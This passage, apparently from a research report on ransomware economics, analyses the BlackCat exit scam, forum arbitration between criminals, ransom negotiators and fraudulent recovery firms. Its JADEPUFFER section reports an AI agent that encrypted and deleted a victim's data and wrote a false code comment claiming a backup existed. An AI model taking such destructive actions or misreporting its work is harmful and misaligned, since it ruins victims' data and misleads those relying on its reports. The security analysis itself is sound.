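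RansomHub was a gang that had started recruiting affiliates in February 2024. According to Trellix's *Gang Wars*, its operator, known as koley, publicly advised Notchy to hold on to the data. In April, Change appeared on RansomHub's leak site with a description identical to the one in Notchy's complaint. BenefitsPRO (2024) recounts that RansomHub told Wired it was associated with the affiliate who still had the files.

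On 15 April RansomHub posted screenshots that it said came from the records of insurers including Medicare (ThreatDown, *Ransomware group starts leaking Change Healthcare data*). A day later the gang replaced the threat with an offer to sell the data to anyone (Dissent, 2024, *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers*). Two weeks later, Witty told the Senate that the files could cover "a substantial proportion of people in America".

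Some forum users claimed that RansomHub was BlackCat under a new name, which would mean that the same people had demanded a ransom from Change twice. Trellix found no evidence for this claim.

### Why closing paid better than continuing

BlackCat's affiliates earned between 60% and 90% of each ransom, according to Krebs on Security. The gang had raised the top rate to 90% after the FBI's raid in December, presumably to stop affiliates from leaving. The table shows how much the gang stood to gain by keeping Notchy's share for itself, at the lowest and highest rates.

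| | Affiliate is owed 60% | Affiliate is owed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| BlackCat's own share of $22 million | $8.8 million | $2.2 million |
| Extra money from cheating | $13.2 million | $19.8 million |
| Further ransoms of $22 million needed to earn that extra honestly | 1.5 | 9 |

The higher commission made cheating more attractive because the gang earned less from each honest deal and held more of other people's money.

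The address that received the ransom had handled close to $94 million, according to PCrisk's *The Great BlackCat Ransomware Heist*, which cites the news site Bleeping Computer. Excluding this payment, the total was about $72 million. If all of that was ransom money, BlackCat's share after paying affiliates a 90% commission would have been $7.2 million, well under the $19.8 million it could take at once from Notchy. With a 60% commission, its share would have been $28.8 million, and carrying on might have been the better choice. This is a rough guide to what the gang could expect, since it may have used other addresses too.

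A general rule follows for any gang that collects ransoms on its affiliates' behalf. Let a be the affiliate's share, and suppose that every ransom has the same size R. Cheating gains the gang aR once. Paying the affiliate preserves an income of (1 − a)R from each later ransom, which is worth (1 − a)R · δ/(1 − δ) today, with the risk of closure included in the discount factor δ. Paying is the better choice when

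δ ≥ a.

A gang that gives its affiliates 90% of each ransom needs a δ of at least 0.9 for paying them to be worthwhile. If the affiliate's share is a and the ransom in hand is k times the usual size, the threshold becomes ka/(ka + 1 − a). For a 90% share and a ransom ten times the usual size, that is 0.989. Even a gang that valued future money as highly as present money would then cheat if it thought it had much more than a 1% chance of closing before its next payment.

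BlackCat had reason to think its chances were worse than that, because the FBI had broken into its systems in December and police had just taken over LockBit. Nobody outside the gang knows whether the administrators had planned to leave since the raid and were waiting for a large payment, or decided to leave only when the payment arrived. Either way, they no longer needed affiliates to trust the BlackCat name.

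Notchy said he had worked with BlackCat for a long time, but the gang still cheated him. It had paid him earlier because it wanted his next attack, and affiliates could not tell from its record of payments when that would change.

The rule assumes that affiliates abandon a gang after it cheats once. Some gangs have survived accusations of cheating, so the temptation to cheat may be stronger than the rule implies, especially when the affiliate is a newcomer with few friends.

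### The affiliate who had promised nothing

UnitedHealth made its deal with BlackCat, but Notchy's team had a copy of the data. Notchy had some reason to respect the deal as long as he expected to be paid. Once BlackCat kept his money, the files were all he had gained from the attack. A better record of treating victims fairly would not have prevented this, because the dispute was between BlackCat and Notchy over a ransom UnitedHealth had already paid.

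Affiliates can also cheat the gang. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes Azazel, an affiliate of The Gentlemen whose servers the security company CloudSEK found exposed. Azazel ran his own leak site, extorted more than two dozen victims and kept the proceeds instead of sharing them with the gang. He also had a 22-terabyte vault for long-term storage, while most of the gang's affiliates use temporary cloud storage or rented servers. A victim who paid The Gentlemen to delete data Azazel had stolen would have been relying on a gang that did not control the vault.

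### How criminals settle disputes

Unlike ransomware victims, cheated criminals have somewhere to complain. Some Russian-language forums have a section where members bring claims against each other, according to SecurityWeek's *Money, Reputations at Stake in Dark Web Courtrooms*, which draws on research by Jon DiMaggio of the security company Analyst1. The complainant opens a thread, names the defendant and posts evidence such as chat logs and payment records. The defendant replies, other members may comment, and a forum administrator decides.

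*Online criminals have created their pseudo court system on the dark web* (Vanian, 2021) reports that an arbitration case usually takes about a week and that payouts average less than $20,000. One forum had more than 600 arbitration threads. Threatpost mentions awards as high as $20 million, but that is hard to reconcile with the average, and SecurityWeek describes the largest sums only as amounts plaintiffs sought. In one case, an arbitrator rejected a $2 million claim against two Conti affiliates.

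DiMaggio says losers almost always pay. A forum bans those who refuse, and few criminals will work with a new account that has no history. Most claims are for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, so paying is much cheaper than starting again. Some gangs also help fund the forum courts, because affiliates are more willing to join a gang that submits to the courts.

Forums also offer protection before a deal goes wrong. On Exploit and XSS, two of the oldest forums, a buyer and seller can ask a guarantor, who is a senior member of the forum's staff, to hold the buyer's money until the seller delivers, sometimes for a percentage, according to ReliaQuest. This works better for the sale of a stolen password than for a ransom, which the victim sends straight to the criminals. For ransoms, a gang can instead leave a deposit with the forum, which the administrator can use to compensate affiliates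 the gang fails to pay.

### LockBit and the $4 million claim

In January 2024 a user called michon gave LockBit access to a company's network, and LockBit extorted a payment from the company. Sentsova and DiMaggio reconstruct the quarrel that followed in *This Forum is a Bunch of Communists and They Set Me Up*. michon wanted $4 million, but LockBitSupp replied that nobody would pay that much for access to a network. michon took the case to XSS, where the administrator told LockBitSupp to hand over 10% of the proceeds. LockBitSupp refused. On 30 January XSS banned him and marked his account "Ripper", the forums' word for a swindler. Exploit also banned him.

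LockBitSupp then appealed to RAMP. Its administrator ruled on 4 February that LockBitSupp had broken no agreement, because the chat logs showed that the two men had never settled on a price. Sentsova and DiMaggio consider this the fairer reading, and the XSS administrator had also accepted that no price was agreed in advance. But XSS and Exploit kept their bans, and no higher authority could reconcile the forums' opposite verdicts.

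A gang with a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars thus lost to a complainant who had opened his account less than three weeks earlier. That could somewhat reassure newcomers, although grudges may have influenced the ruling. LockBitSupp blamed personal ties between the administrator and his opponents. The ban also had a lasting effect on his reputation. More than a year later, when he insulted a rival gang, Qilin, on RAMP, its representative answered that people did not want to work with a gang that constantly scammed its affiliates. It is impossible to say how much business LockBit lost through the ban, because the police operation came only three weeks later.

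### Penalties for a gang that is leaving

Expulsion worked as a threat against people who wanted to keep trading, but BlackCat's representative was not one of them. His last message on RAMP, in Trellix's translation, included the line "You can delete this account, I won't login here again". Notchy did not get his money by complaining, but he did warn other affiliates, and koley said that some of those BlackCat had cheated were joining RansomHub.

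A gang's forum deposit can still be used to compensate its partners after the gang closes. BlackCat's predecessor, DarkSide, shut down in May 2021 under American pressure after its attack on the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier. An affiliate who was owed 80% of a ransom filed a claim on the hacking forum XSS, where DarkSide had deposited 23 bitcoin six months earlier, according to *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* (Dissent, 2021). (Security Affairs gives the figure as 22.) DarkSide said it had no objection, and the XSS administrator began dividing the deposit among claimants in proportion to their losses.

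The deposit was worth a little over $1 million at the time. It would have had to be at least $13 million to remove BlackCat's incentive to cheat Notchy, and closer to $20 million if he was owed 90%. Few gangs would leave that much with a forum administrator, who could disappear with it.

RansomHub instead let affiliates receive the ransom directly or split it at the moment of payment, so that the gang never held their share, according to GuidePoint Security's *RansomSnub*. Qilin had announced a similar arrangement in 2023, as SANS reports. An affiliate paid this way doesn't have to worry that the gang will shut down and keep its share. However, the gang now has to trust the affiliate to pass on its cut.

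The quarrels continued despite the arrangement. RansomHub fell apart in April 2025. Its negotiation chats went offline, and its affiliates moved victims to other gangs' chat systems, whatever stage the negotiations had reached. koley accused Notchy of disloyalty for leaving shortly before a rival attacked RansomHub. In July 2025, an affiliate of Qilin used RAMP's arbitration section to accuse that gang of withholding about $48,000, according to SOCRadar. He went on to lead The Gentlemen, the gang that Azazel later cheated.

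### The forums lose the ransomware business

All of this depended on forums willing to deal with ransomware. XSS and Exploit banned ransomware advertisements within hours of each other in May 2021, and Exploit's administrator explained that ransomware attracted too much attention. RAMP opened two months later to take the business, according to DarkOwl's *Darknet forum RAMP4U seized by FBI* (2026). XSS still heard michon's case against LockBit almost three years after its ban, while reminding members that ransomware was a forbidden subject.

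In July 2025, police in Kyiv arrested an alleged administrator of the XSS forum. Europol said that he had arbitrated disputes and guaranteed transactions, and investigators put his profits from advertising and fees at €7 million, according to The Hacker News (2025). Krebs on Security (2025) reports that when XSS reopened at a new address, members found that their balances had dropped to zero, and the new management asked them for a fresh deposit. The lost balances included money that members had left on the forum as a safeguard against each other.

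The FBI seized RAMP on 28 January 2026. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes it as the only known forum that explicitly allowed gangs to advertise for affiliates. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) reports that some of the trade moved to T1erOne, where newcomers pay $450 or show proof of activity elsewhere, and some to Rehub, where almost anyone can register.

Brokers who sell access to companies' networks moved sales off public forums during 2026, while gangs claimed a record number of victims (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*). Attacks evidently don't depend on having a public place to settle disputes between criminals. But a private deal leaves no public thread, so a swindler's next partner is less likely to have heard of him.

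## Ransom negotiators: go-betweens who remember who cheated

When criminals lose a forum, they lose a place to warn each other about swindlers, which ransomware victims never had. A company normally deals with a gang once, wants to forget the episode, and has no reason to tell the gang's next victim how it went. But the negotiator it hires may face the same gang again the following week, and so can build a record of how the gang behaves.

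S-RM relied on such a record when it reported that the Silent Ransom Group had honoured every settlement S-RM knew of, and so did Coveware when it listed the gangs that had threatened victims again after payment. Remembering past cases also helps negotiators judge threats. Gangs often tell victims that the price will double if they don't pay within 48 hours, but experienced negotiators know that gangs rarely carry out this threat, according to Meurs and colleagues.

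A negotiator can also advise a client not to pay, either because the gang has a bad record or because nobody can check whether it keeps its promise. Coveware takes the second view of promises to delete data. If a gang cheats one of a negotiating firm's clients, it may lose ransoms from later clients because the firm advises them not to pay, even if they have never heard of the first client.

### How much the memory is worth

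A small extension of the reputation model shows how much negotiators raise d, the chance that future victims learn of a broken promise. Suppose every payer hires a negotiating firm, and a firm never again recommends paying a gang that has cheated one of its clients. If a firm advises a share m of the gang's payers, cheating one of them costs the gang a share m of its future income. A gang that doesn't know which firm it faces has a probability m of facing this one, so the firm adds m² to the share of future income the gang expects to lose by cheating. The sum of m² over all firms replaces d in the earlier formula for the smallest discount factor at which the gang returns files.

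| Firms advising the gang's victims | d | Discount factor needed, c = 0.01 | Discount factor needed, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equal firms, each with a private record | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 4 equal firms, each with a private record | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Any number of firms that share one record | 1 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Twenty firms that don't share their records put little pressure on a gang for which returning files is costly. Pooling those records would have the same effect as making every broken promise public.

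These figures overstate the negotiators' effect, because many victims hire nobody, and a gang that can recognise a victim without a negotiator can cheat them at little risk. A negotiating firm also learns only of cheating that its clients notice. It will know if a key never came, and it will probably hear about a second demand, but not about a quiet sale of the client's data. Negotiators therefore do more to enforce the promise to decrypt data than the promise to delete it.

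### What the Dutch data can say about this

Meurs and colleagues write that response firms "likely provide value" by helping victims manage uncertainty and by enforcing the reputation system that keeps trouble after payment rare. Their statistics don't test the claim about reputation because they cover only the steps up to payment. In those steps, victims who used a firm were offered discounts more often, but not larger ones. The team described the cases of trouble after payment individually because it judged them too few for statistics, and it didn't report how many of those victims had used a firm.

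Comparing payers who used a firm with those who didn't would have revealed little about missing keys, because only three of the 119 payers never received a key. If half the payers had used a firm and the firms made no difference, all three failures would have fallen on the half without a firm about one time in eight. The nine further demands would have been a better test, since all nine would fall on that half by chance less than once in 500 times. Even then, companies that can afford a firm differ from those that can't, and a gang might treat them better because of those differences.

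The idea that response firms keep gangs honest is plausible and fits the model, but nobody has yet shown it. In the negotiation transcripts, victims paid in about 7% of the 45 chats with LockBit 3.0, compared with 31% to 35% of the chats with Akira, Conti and REvil. Negotiators steering their clients away from a gang with a bad record could explain this gap. But LockBit also gave an average discount of only about 8%, against 22% to 41% for the other three, and Meurs and colleagues attribute its low payment rate to inflexible pricing.

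### How kidnap insurers kept order

Kidnapping for ransom has the same problem, since a family or employer usually pays a given kidnapper only once. Anja Shortland, a political economist, studied the insurers at Lloyd's of London who cover this risk. In *Kidnap*, a summary of her book for SIOE, a society of economists, she explains that about 20 underwriters dominate the world market, share information and follow a common protocol. When a kidnapping happens, experienced consultants help the family or employer find a price that satisfies the kidnapper without leaving him a profit to brag about.

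Keeping the ransom low matters because it affects future kidnappings. In *Held to ransom*, Shortland (2019) asks how employers can look after kidnapped staff without encouraging every armed group in the region to target them repeatedly. A company that paid generously would get its own employee back sooner but raise the price for everyone else. According to RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, which compares kidnap insurance with ransomware, insurers prevent this by controlling negotiations and ensuring that firms in the market don't compete on terms that would destabilise it.

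Shortland reports that 97.5% of kidnap victims come home alive. By coincidence, the same share of payers in the Dutch files received a decryptor. The outcomes aren't equivalent, since a decryptor may arrive late or work badly. Still, ransomware gangs seem to hand over keys fairly reliably without a club of insurers to discipline them, which suggests the club may matter more for prices than for delivery. Shortland credits the insurers with keeping kidnappings rare and cheap to resolve, whereas the average ransomware payment reported by Coveware rose from about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Gangs attacking larger companies explain part of that rise, but Meurs and colleagues take the increase as a reason to doubt negotiators' skill.

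Ransomware has no equivalent of the 20 underwriters. Coveware, S-RM, DigitalMint and many other firms compete to negotiate ransoms, and no small group can shut out a firm that overpays. Cyber insurers don't seem to fill that role either. In the Dutch files, insured victims got smaller discounts than uninsured ones, and insurance had no detectable effect on whether victims paid.

There are also many gangs, and their names don't last. The 237 transcripts alone cover 23 gangs, and half the groups that first appeared in mid-2025 were gone within about five months. A negotiator's record of such a gang may be out of date before it is long enough to be useful.

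The firms don't keep a shared record of the gangs' conduct either. Each firm's knowledge of the gangs is confidential and helps it win clients, so it has little reason to share that knowledge with competitors. Meurs and colleagues call for victims, police, response firms and insurers to share more data, partly so that victims could tell whether a "discount" is genuine. Registries that record AI agents' conduct are an attempt to build a similar record for software traders. But even with a complete record, ransomware would differ from kidnapping, because a gang can return stolen data and keep a copy.

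### Firms accused of paying in secret

A negotiator's record helps a client only if the negotiator is honest, which is hard for clients to check. MonsterCloud, a Florida company, told ransomware victims not to pay and offered to recover their files with "proprietary tools". Prosecutors allege it had none. According to the Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026), MonsterCloud's owner, Zohar Pinhasi, secretly bought keys from the attackers and billed clients for technical recovery. Prosecutors put his clients' bills at over $19 million in total and the ransoms he paid at over $8 million. In August 2023 he allegedly paid a ransom of about $8,200 and charged the client about $150,000.

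Pinhasi appeared in a New York federal court on 7 October 2026 on two counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. MonsterCloud did not respond to requests for comment for *DOJ charges ransomware recovery CEO for secretly paying hackers* (Greig, 2026). In 2019 Pinhasi denied lying to clients and said that his methods were a trade secret.

Dudley (2026), in *Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims*, reports that he made that denial to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom that had published much the same accusations seven years before the indictment. If the charges are true, a client still paid $150,000 four years after that exposé, even though the company had a fixed name and anyone could find the report with a search engine. Victims in the middle of an attack may not look, or may want to believe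 in a way out that doesn't involve paying criminals.

A second case, apparently unrelated to MonsterCloud, became public in November. The Department of Justice's *Colombian National Indicted in Scheme to Defraud Victims of Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes similar charges against Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, co-founder of another Florida company. Krebs (2026), in *CTO of 'RansomwareHelp' Indicted for Wire Fraud*, identifies the company as RansomwareHelp and describes a June 2026 test in which FBI agents played both the victim and the gang. Palacio allegedly bargained the fake gang down from about $13,000 to about $6,000 in bitcoin, then billed the fake victim $16,010, including a diagnostic fee. Police arrested him in Las Vegas on 22 October. He faces three unproven counts of wire fraud.

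Krebs also reports that in 2024 RansomwareHelp quoted a small accounting firm $438,880 to recover from a LockBit attack. The firm consulted Paul Ihme of the security company Soteria, who found a single surviving copy of the ransom note in a backup. Ihme believes RansomwareHelp had used its remote access to delete the others so that the client could not contact the gang. When he opened LockBit's chat, he found that someone had been negotiating there for days and pleading with the gang not to tell the victim. The accounting firm switched to an established negotiator and paid about half the quoted sum.

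Clients of such a company can check whether their files open, but not how the company unlocked them. If the allegations are right, some clients would have reported in surveys, in good faith, that they recovered their data without paying a ransom, and only the company would have had a record of how the gang behaved.

The gangs did know who their regular customers were. Coveware's *Beware of Dishonest Ransomware Recovery firms* (2018) reports that recovery firms could enter a discount code on the payment site run by GandCrab, a gang of the time. Entering the code opened a chat that the victim could not see. Coveware had a code itself and says it passed the whole discount on to clients. These features are more direct evidence than anything in the Dutch files that a gang valued repeat business from go-betweens. Even a dishonest firm that secretly buys keys needs them to work, which gives the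 gang a reason to deliver.

### Go-betweens on the gang's side

In August 2026 GuidePoint Security described a stranger variation. Victims of three gangs (DragonForce, Settra and Anubis) received emails from "Ransom Busters", which said it hacked criminals' servers and had found the victims' data there. It offered to delete the data for $20,000 to $60,000 and claimed it could help with decryption. The attacks weren't yet public, so the victims had reason to wonder how Ransom Busters knew about them.

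GuidePoint Security concludes with moderate confidence in *Beware the Ransomware Rescuer* that Ransom Busters is a single affiliate who works with several gangs and diverts victims' payments to himself. In two cases it investigated, GuidePoint found the same tools, the same attacker's computer name and the same password on a hidden account. The overlap could also come from a kit that one gang gives its affiliates, but GuidePoint thinks this is less likely because the pattern extends across several gangs. It has not identified the person.

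The fees are low. An affiliate who gets 80% of each ransom would earn as much from a $75,000 ransom as from a $60,000 fee he didn't have to share. He may be targeting victims who would refuse to pay a gang but might pay a rescuer. Anyone who pays him gets a promise to delete the data from someone with even less of a track record than the gang, and the gang, which has received nothing, can still publish it.

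American courts have already convicted three men who worked in incident response. One of them, Angelo Martino, negotiated with gangs for clients of DigitalMint. From April 2023 he sold five of those clients' negotiating positions to BlackCat, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Markovic (2026) notes in *Data recovery firm co-founder accused of cashing in on ransomware victims* that the information included the limits of their insurance policies. A gang can use those limits to judge how much to demand.

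Martino also attacked companies with Kevin Martin, who joined him at DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg, who worked for another response firm. They used BlackCat's software and agreed to give the gang 20% of each ransom, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which would have left each man roughly $320,000. All three pleaded guilty. Goldberg and Martin received four years each on 30 April 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July. Police have seized $10 million of Martino's assets, and the court scheduled a hearing for 17 September on compensating his victims.

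Martino's clients could not have detected his betrayal, just as a victim who pays a ransom cannot detect a secret copy of her data. They saw a price but could not know what it would have been with an honest negotiator. But unlike a gang, Martino had a real name, an employer and a home in Florida, so courts could punish him for breaking his word, although not in time to help his clients.

### Do negotiators keep the trade going?

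If negotiators make gangs more reliable, the reputation model implies that they also make gangs richer. The client is better off dealing with a reliable gang, but the gang's extra profit pays for attacks on other people. Meurs and colleagues say it is unclear whether an orderly criminal market is best for society, and note that researchers on other kinds of cybercrime recommend disrupting trust between criminals.

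Their data give this objection some support. Victims who used a response firm were more likely to negotiate, and victims who negotiated were more likely to pay. The team found no direct link between using a firm and paying, but only after controlling for whether the victim had negotiated and been offered a discount. Those are the steps through which a firm would be expected to influence payment. The link could also run the other way, if companies already inclined to pay are more likely to call a negotiator.

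But negotiators also often help victims refuse to pay. Nearly 80% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. Some of the remaining victims would have paid anyway. The accounting firm told Ihme that it could not stay in business without the data. An honest negotiator halved its bill, though nobody has shown that LockBit received less as a result. The objection therefore applies mainly to decryption keys, which gangs usually deliver and desperate companies need. Coveware's advice on deletion promises takes money away from the gangs.

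Meurs and colleagues oppose a ban on payments because it could ruin victims who have no backups. They prefer a tax or a legal cap on ransoms. With a cap, a negotiator could truthfully tell a gang that the client is not allowed to pay more, so the law would hold ransoms down as the kidnap underwriters do by agreement. A cap would also make information like Martino's less valuable, since a gang gains little from learning that a victim is insured for $5 million if the victim can legally pay only $1 million.

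## JADEPUFFER: an AI agent's ransomware that could not return the data

A negotiator's record helps a client predict whether a gang will hand over a key. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an attack in which an AI agent encrypted a victim's records and left a ransom note, but apparently had not kept the only key that could unlock them.

Sysdig named the operator behind the attack JADEPUFFER. In the company's 1 July report, *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls the attack the first documented case of a language model running an entire extortion operation. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, the settings that a company's programs need to run and find one another. It deleted the originals and their history, then added a database table containing a note, a Bitcoin address and an email address.

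The agent's program generated a random key and printed it once, without saving it or sending it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The agent corrected its own errors, so it evidently read the output of its commands, and a copy of the key may have survived in a session log. That copy would have helped the victim only if the operator had kept the log and thought to look in it.

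The agent then deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up their contents to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. So even if the key had survived, it would have restored only the settings.

The Bitcoin address in the note is a sample address that appears throughout developer documentation. It also works. It has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, and somebody empties it after every deposit. Clark suggests that either the model reproduced the address from its training data, in which case a victim's payment would have gone to an unrelated person, or the operator controls it. Sysdig could not tell which.

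### Who was in charge

Clark bases the case for autonomy mainly on how the attacker worked. Its code was full of comments explaining the choice of targets, which people seldom write in commands they will use once. It diagnosed one failure and wrote a working 15-line fix in 31 seconds. It acted on ordinary prose that Sysdig says a scanner would not have understood, and it issued more than 600 distinct commands in a short time. This is strong evidence that a model wrote and ran the commands, but much weaker evidence about who chose the victim or what instructions the agent was given, because Sysdig could not see its prompt or configuration.

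The security company Expel replied within a week. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Expel analyst Aaron Walton, who complains that news reports were treating JADEPUFFER as the name of the agent and overlooking the operator. Walton says that a human directed the model like an amateur, letting it encrypt a system without making sure it stored the keys and without supplying a Bitcoin address. He also worries that blaming the AI lets the person responsible escape blame.

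These accounts are mostly compatible. Sysdig's claim is about who carried out the attack, and Expel's is about who ordered it. Clark later wrote of a human pointing an agent at a target. RUSI says that a human oversaw the attack at every stage, but Sysdig's evidence doesn't show that, and a 31-second repair leaves little time for supervision. Nobody outside the operation knows whether the operator told the agent to keep the key. If the operator only told it to hold the data to ransom, the agent left out a step that a human extortionist would consider essential.

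Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) suggests that the operator deliberately left out the key and the payment system to rehearse the attack without the risk of being traced. The article compares it with NotPetya, a 2017 state attack that looked like ransomware but that even its makers could not reverse. It argues mainly that an attacker so precise elsewhere would not have been careless about getting paid. But a model can write good code for each step it attempts and still omit a step. The article also calls the sample address permanently empty, which the 737 transactions contradict.

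The operator's next move is also hard to reconcile with a cautious rehearsal. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the operator attacked again within three weeks, using the same email address, which Sysdig had just published. This time the agent used a purpose-built program that encrypts its file-encryption key with the operator's public key, as most established ransomware does. Whoever holds the matching private key can unlock the files, so the operator could now, in principle, keep a promise to decrypt them. The new note promised a key within 48 hours and threatened to destroy it if the victim did not get in touch within seven days. Sysdig found no leak site and no sign that the attacker had stolen any data, so decryption was all the operator was selling.

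### Failing to deliver and deciding to cheat

Nothing in the code Sysdig published suggests that the agent chose to withhold a key it could have given the victim, as a cheating gang would. The program displayed the key, which a program designed to withhold it would have no reason to do. The first note also didn't explicitly promise a key. It said that the data was encrypted and told the victim where to pay and whom to contact, leaving the victim to infer that paying would get the data back.

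The false comment about a backup was not meant for the victim, but the operator might have believed it and promised, in good faith, to restore databases that no longer existed. LockBit's affiliates similarly promised to delete data without knowing that the gang kept it.

Once the key no longer exists, a gang can't restore the data, even to protect its later ransoms. The risk of losing those ransoms at most gives the gang a reason to test its software before using it, and an attacker who expects to use a name only once has little reason to do so.

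However, researchers can often tell from a gang's software whether the gang is able to return the data, without anyone paying a ransom, though they cannot tell whether it plans to cheat. The detection probability in the reputation model can therefore be much higher for a defect than for a decision to cheat.

In 2022 two researchers found that ransomware from a new gang, Onyx, in effect deleted every file larger than two megabytes, SC Magazine reported. Onyx had built it with Chaos, a ransomware kit whose unfinished latest version had the same fault. Ransomware from Sicarii, a gang that began advertising for affiliates in December 2025, creates a new key pair each time it runs and discards the private key, according to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*. Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, the security company that found the fault, told victims not to pay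 because they would get nothing useful back.

The third, VECT, also appeared in December 2025. It encrypts up to four pieces of each file larger than 128 kilobytes, using a different random number for each piece. Decryption requires all of these numbers, but the program saves only the last. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) therefore classes it as a wiper, a program that destroys data. According to the company's breakdown, the permanent loss is at most 96 kilobytes per file, so specialists might salvage much of a very large file. But the loss includes the start of the file, where many formats keep the information needed to open the rest.

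The usual test of unlocking a few sample files would expose some of these faults and miss others.

| Ransomware | What nobody can recover | Would unlocking a small sample file reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Onyx | Files over 2 MB | No |
| Sicarii | Everything it encrypts | Yes |
| VECT 2.0 | Three of the four encrypted pieces of any file over 128 KB | No |
| JADEPUFFER, first attack | The encrypted settings and the deleted databases | Yes |

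A victim should therefore ask the gang to unlock a large file as well as a small one. Even then, a gang that stole the files before encrypting them could return its own copy and pretend to have unlocked the victim's.

A defect can also become fraud once the seller knows about it. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told SC Magazine that if Onyx's developers knew about the fault and left it in place, they intended to cheat people. The same applies to anyone who sells decryption for VECT now that Check Point Research has published the flaw. VECT also serves its affiliates poorly, because it lets them choose an encryption speed and then ignores the choice.

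Inspecting the software is less useful when an agent writes new code for each attack. JADEPUFFER's first victim faced improvised scripts that no researcher had examined and that the agent might never use again. Even if an earlier script had saved its key, that would be weak evidence that the next one would. The second attack used a fixed program, which researchers could test on behalf of later victims.

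Researchers suspect AI in the other recent cases, but the evidence is thin. Halcyon has moderate confidence that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools that contributed to the error. Check Point Research found that VECT, unlike most current ransomware, refuses to run in Ukraine, and suggests that either a model wrote that part from outdated material or the gang reused old code. Onyx had a similar fault in 2022 that can be explained without AI. Sicarii also may not be a normal business. Check Point thinks its Israeli branding may be a pretence, in which case its owners may care less about being paid.

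### Attackers without a name to protect

In *Awkward Adolescence* (April 2024), the security company GuidePoint argued that small, unestablished groups were much more likely than large gangs to deceive victims, demand a second payment or fail to supply a working decryptor. The company knew of no second demands by LockBit, BlackCat or Black Basta in 2022 or 2023, but it had seen several by affiliates of Phobos, a ransomware product that sells for $100 to $150 on criminal forums.

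One Phobos affiliate demanded $70,000 from a small business and agreed to $17,500. After receiving the money, the affiliate sent a program that only retrieved the locked key from the victim's machines, then asked for another $17,500 for the decryptor. When the affiliate was shown the written agreement, it replied that "the final price is what it is". A group calling itself DATAF LOCKER accepted $150,000 from a mid-sized business, supplied a decryptor for some of the victim's machines and demanded $150,000 more for the rest. Negotiators had looked the group up at the start of the talks and found only AI-generated references to it.

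Both attackers tried to double their income from a victim who had already paid. In the reputation model's example where decryption costs the attacker little, the discount factor must be at least 0.04 for honesty to be the more profitable choice. A second ransom as large as the first raises that minimum to about 0.68, even if every later victim hears of it. If only one in ten such demands becomes known, the minimum is about 0.95, and an attacker with no established name has even less to lose.

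GuidePoint also suggests that some attackers demand more money to hide that they cannot decrypt anything. As long as the victim refuses to pay more, the attacker never has to admit that there is no working key. Surveys that count missing keys and dishonest second demands separately may therefore be describing some of the same failures.

GuidePoint relies on its own casework and conversations with others in the industry, and it gives no failure rates for large or small groups. It says gangs meet the usual expectations in the vast majority of cases, but then calls several kinds of broken deal almost as likely. Its comparison between large and small groups is more convincing than any estimate of how often either cheats.

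### A record number of victims and brands

Unestablished attackers make up a growing share of the market. Gangs listed 2,830 victims on leak sites between July and September 2026, the highest quarterly total on record, according to Check Point Research figures summarised in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). The research firm Comparitech separately counted 2,627 claimed attacks, also a record, as reported in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026).

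Check Point counted 117 brands with at least one victim, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest gangs' share of victims fell from 71% in the first quarter to 49% in the third. The table converts those shares into approximate victim counts, using the quarterly totals in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*.

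| Quarter of 2026 | Victims listed | By the ten largest gangs | By all other gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,122 | 1,510 | 610 |
| Second | 2,139 | 1,240 | 900 |
| Third | 2,830 | 1,390 | 1,440 |

The ten largest gangs listed fewer victims in the third quarter than in the first, while the total for all other gangs more than doubled. But those other victims were spread over 107 brands, about one a week for each, so few of these brands can cite many victims who paid and were satisfied.

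Some gangs last only a few months. Orova appeared in July, listed 35 victims in August, and listed only two in September. Spanish and German police, working with Europol, shut down another gang, KillSec, and arrested three people, including a 16-year-old suspected operator. It can also be unclear who is behind an established name. In September someone calling themselves ShinyHunters broke into CL0P's leak site and demanded money and a public apology, and researchers questioned whether a rival was using the name.

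Patrick Bourk, an executive at the insurance broker Navacord, says negotiators used to know which groups they were dealing with and could judge whether a payment would bring the data back. Negotiators now tell him about hobbyists who steal files and believe they have encrypted them, but don't understand how encryption keys work (Urosevic, 2026, *Ransomware used to have rules. AI just blew them up*). His account is secondhand, and his industry sells insurance against these attacks. It does match GuidePoint's account from two years earlier, although he puts more of the blame on AI.

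### How newcomers cost older gangs trust

Established gangs can lose income even if their own conduct does not change, because victims may judge ransomware as a whole. Suppose the ten largest gangs return files to 97% of victims who pay, all other gangs return them to half, and victims cannot tell the gangs apart. A victim who pays then has about an 83% chance of recovery with the first-quarter mix of attacks and 73% with the third-quarter mix. In the reputation model, the best ransom falls in proportion, so every gang would have to charge about 12% less.

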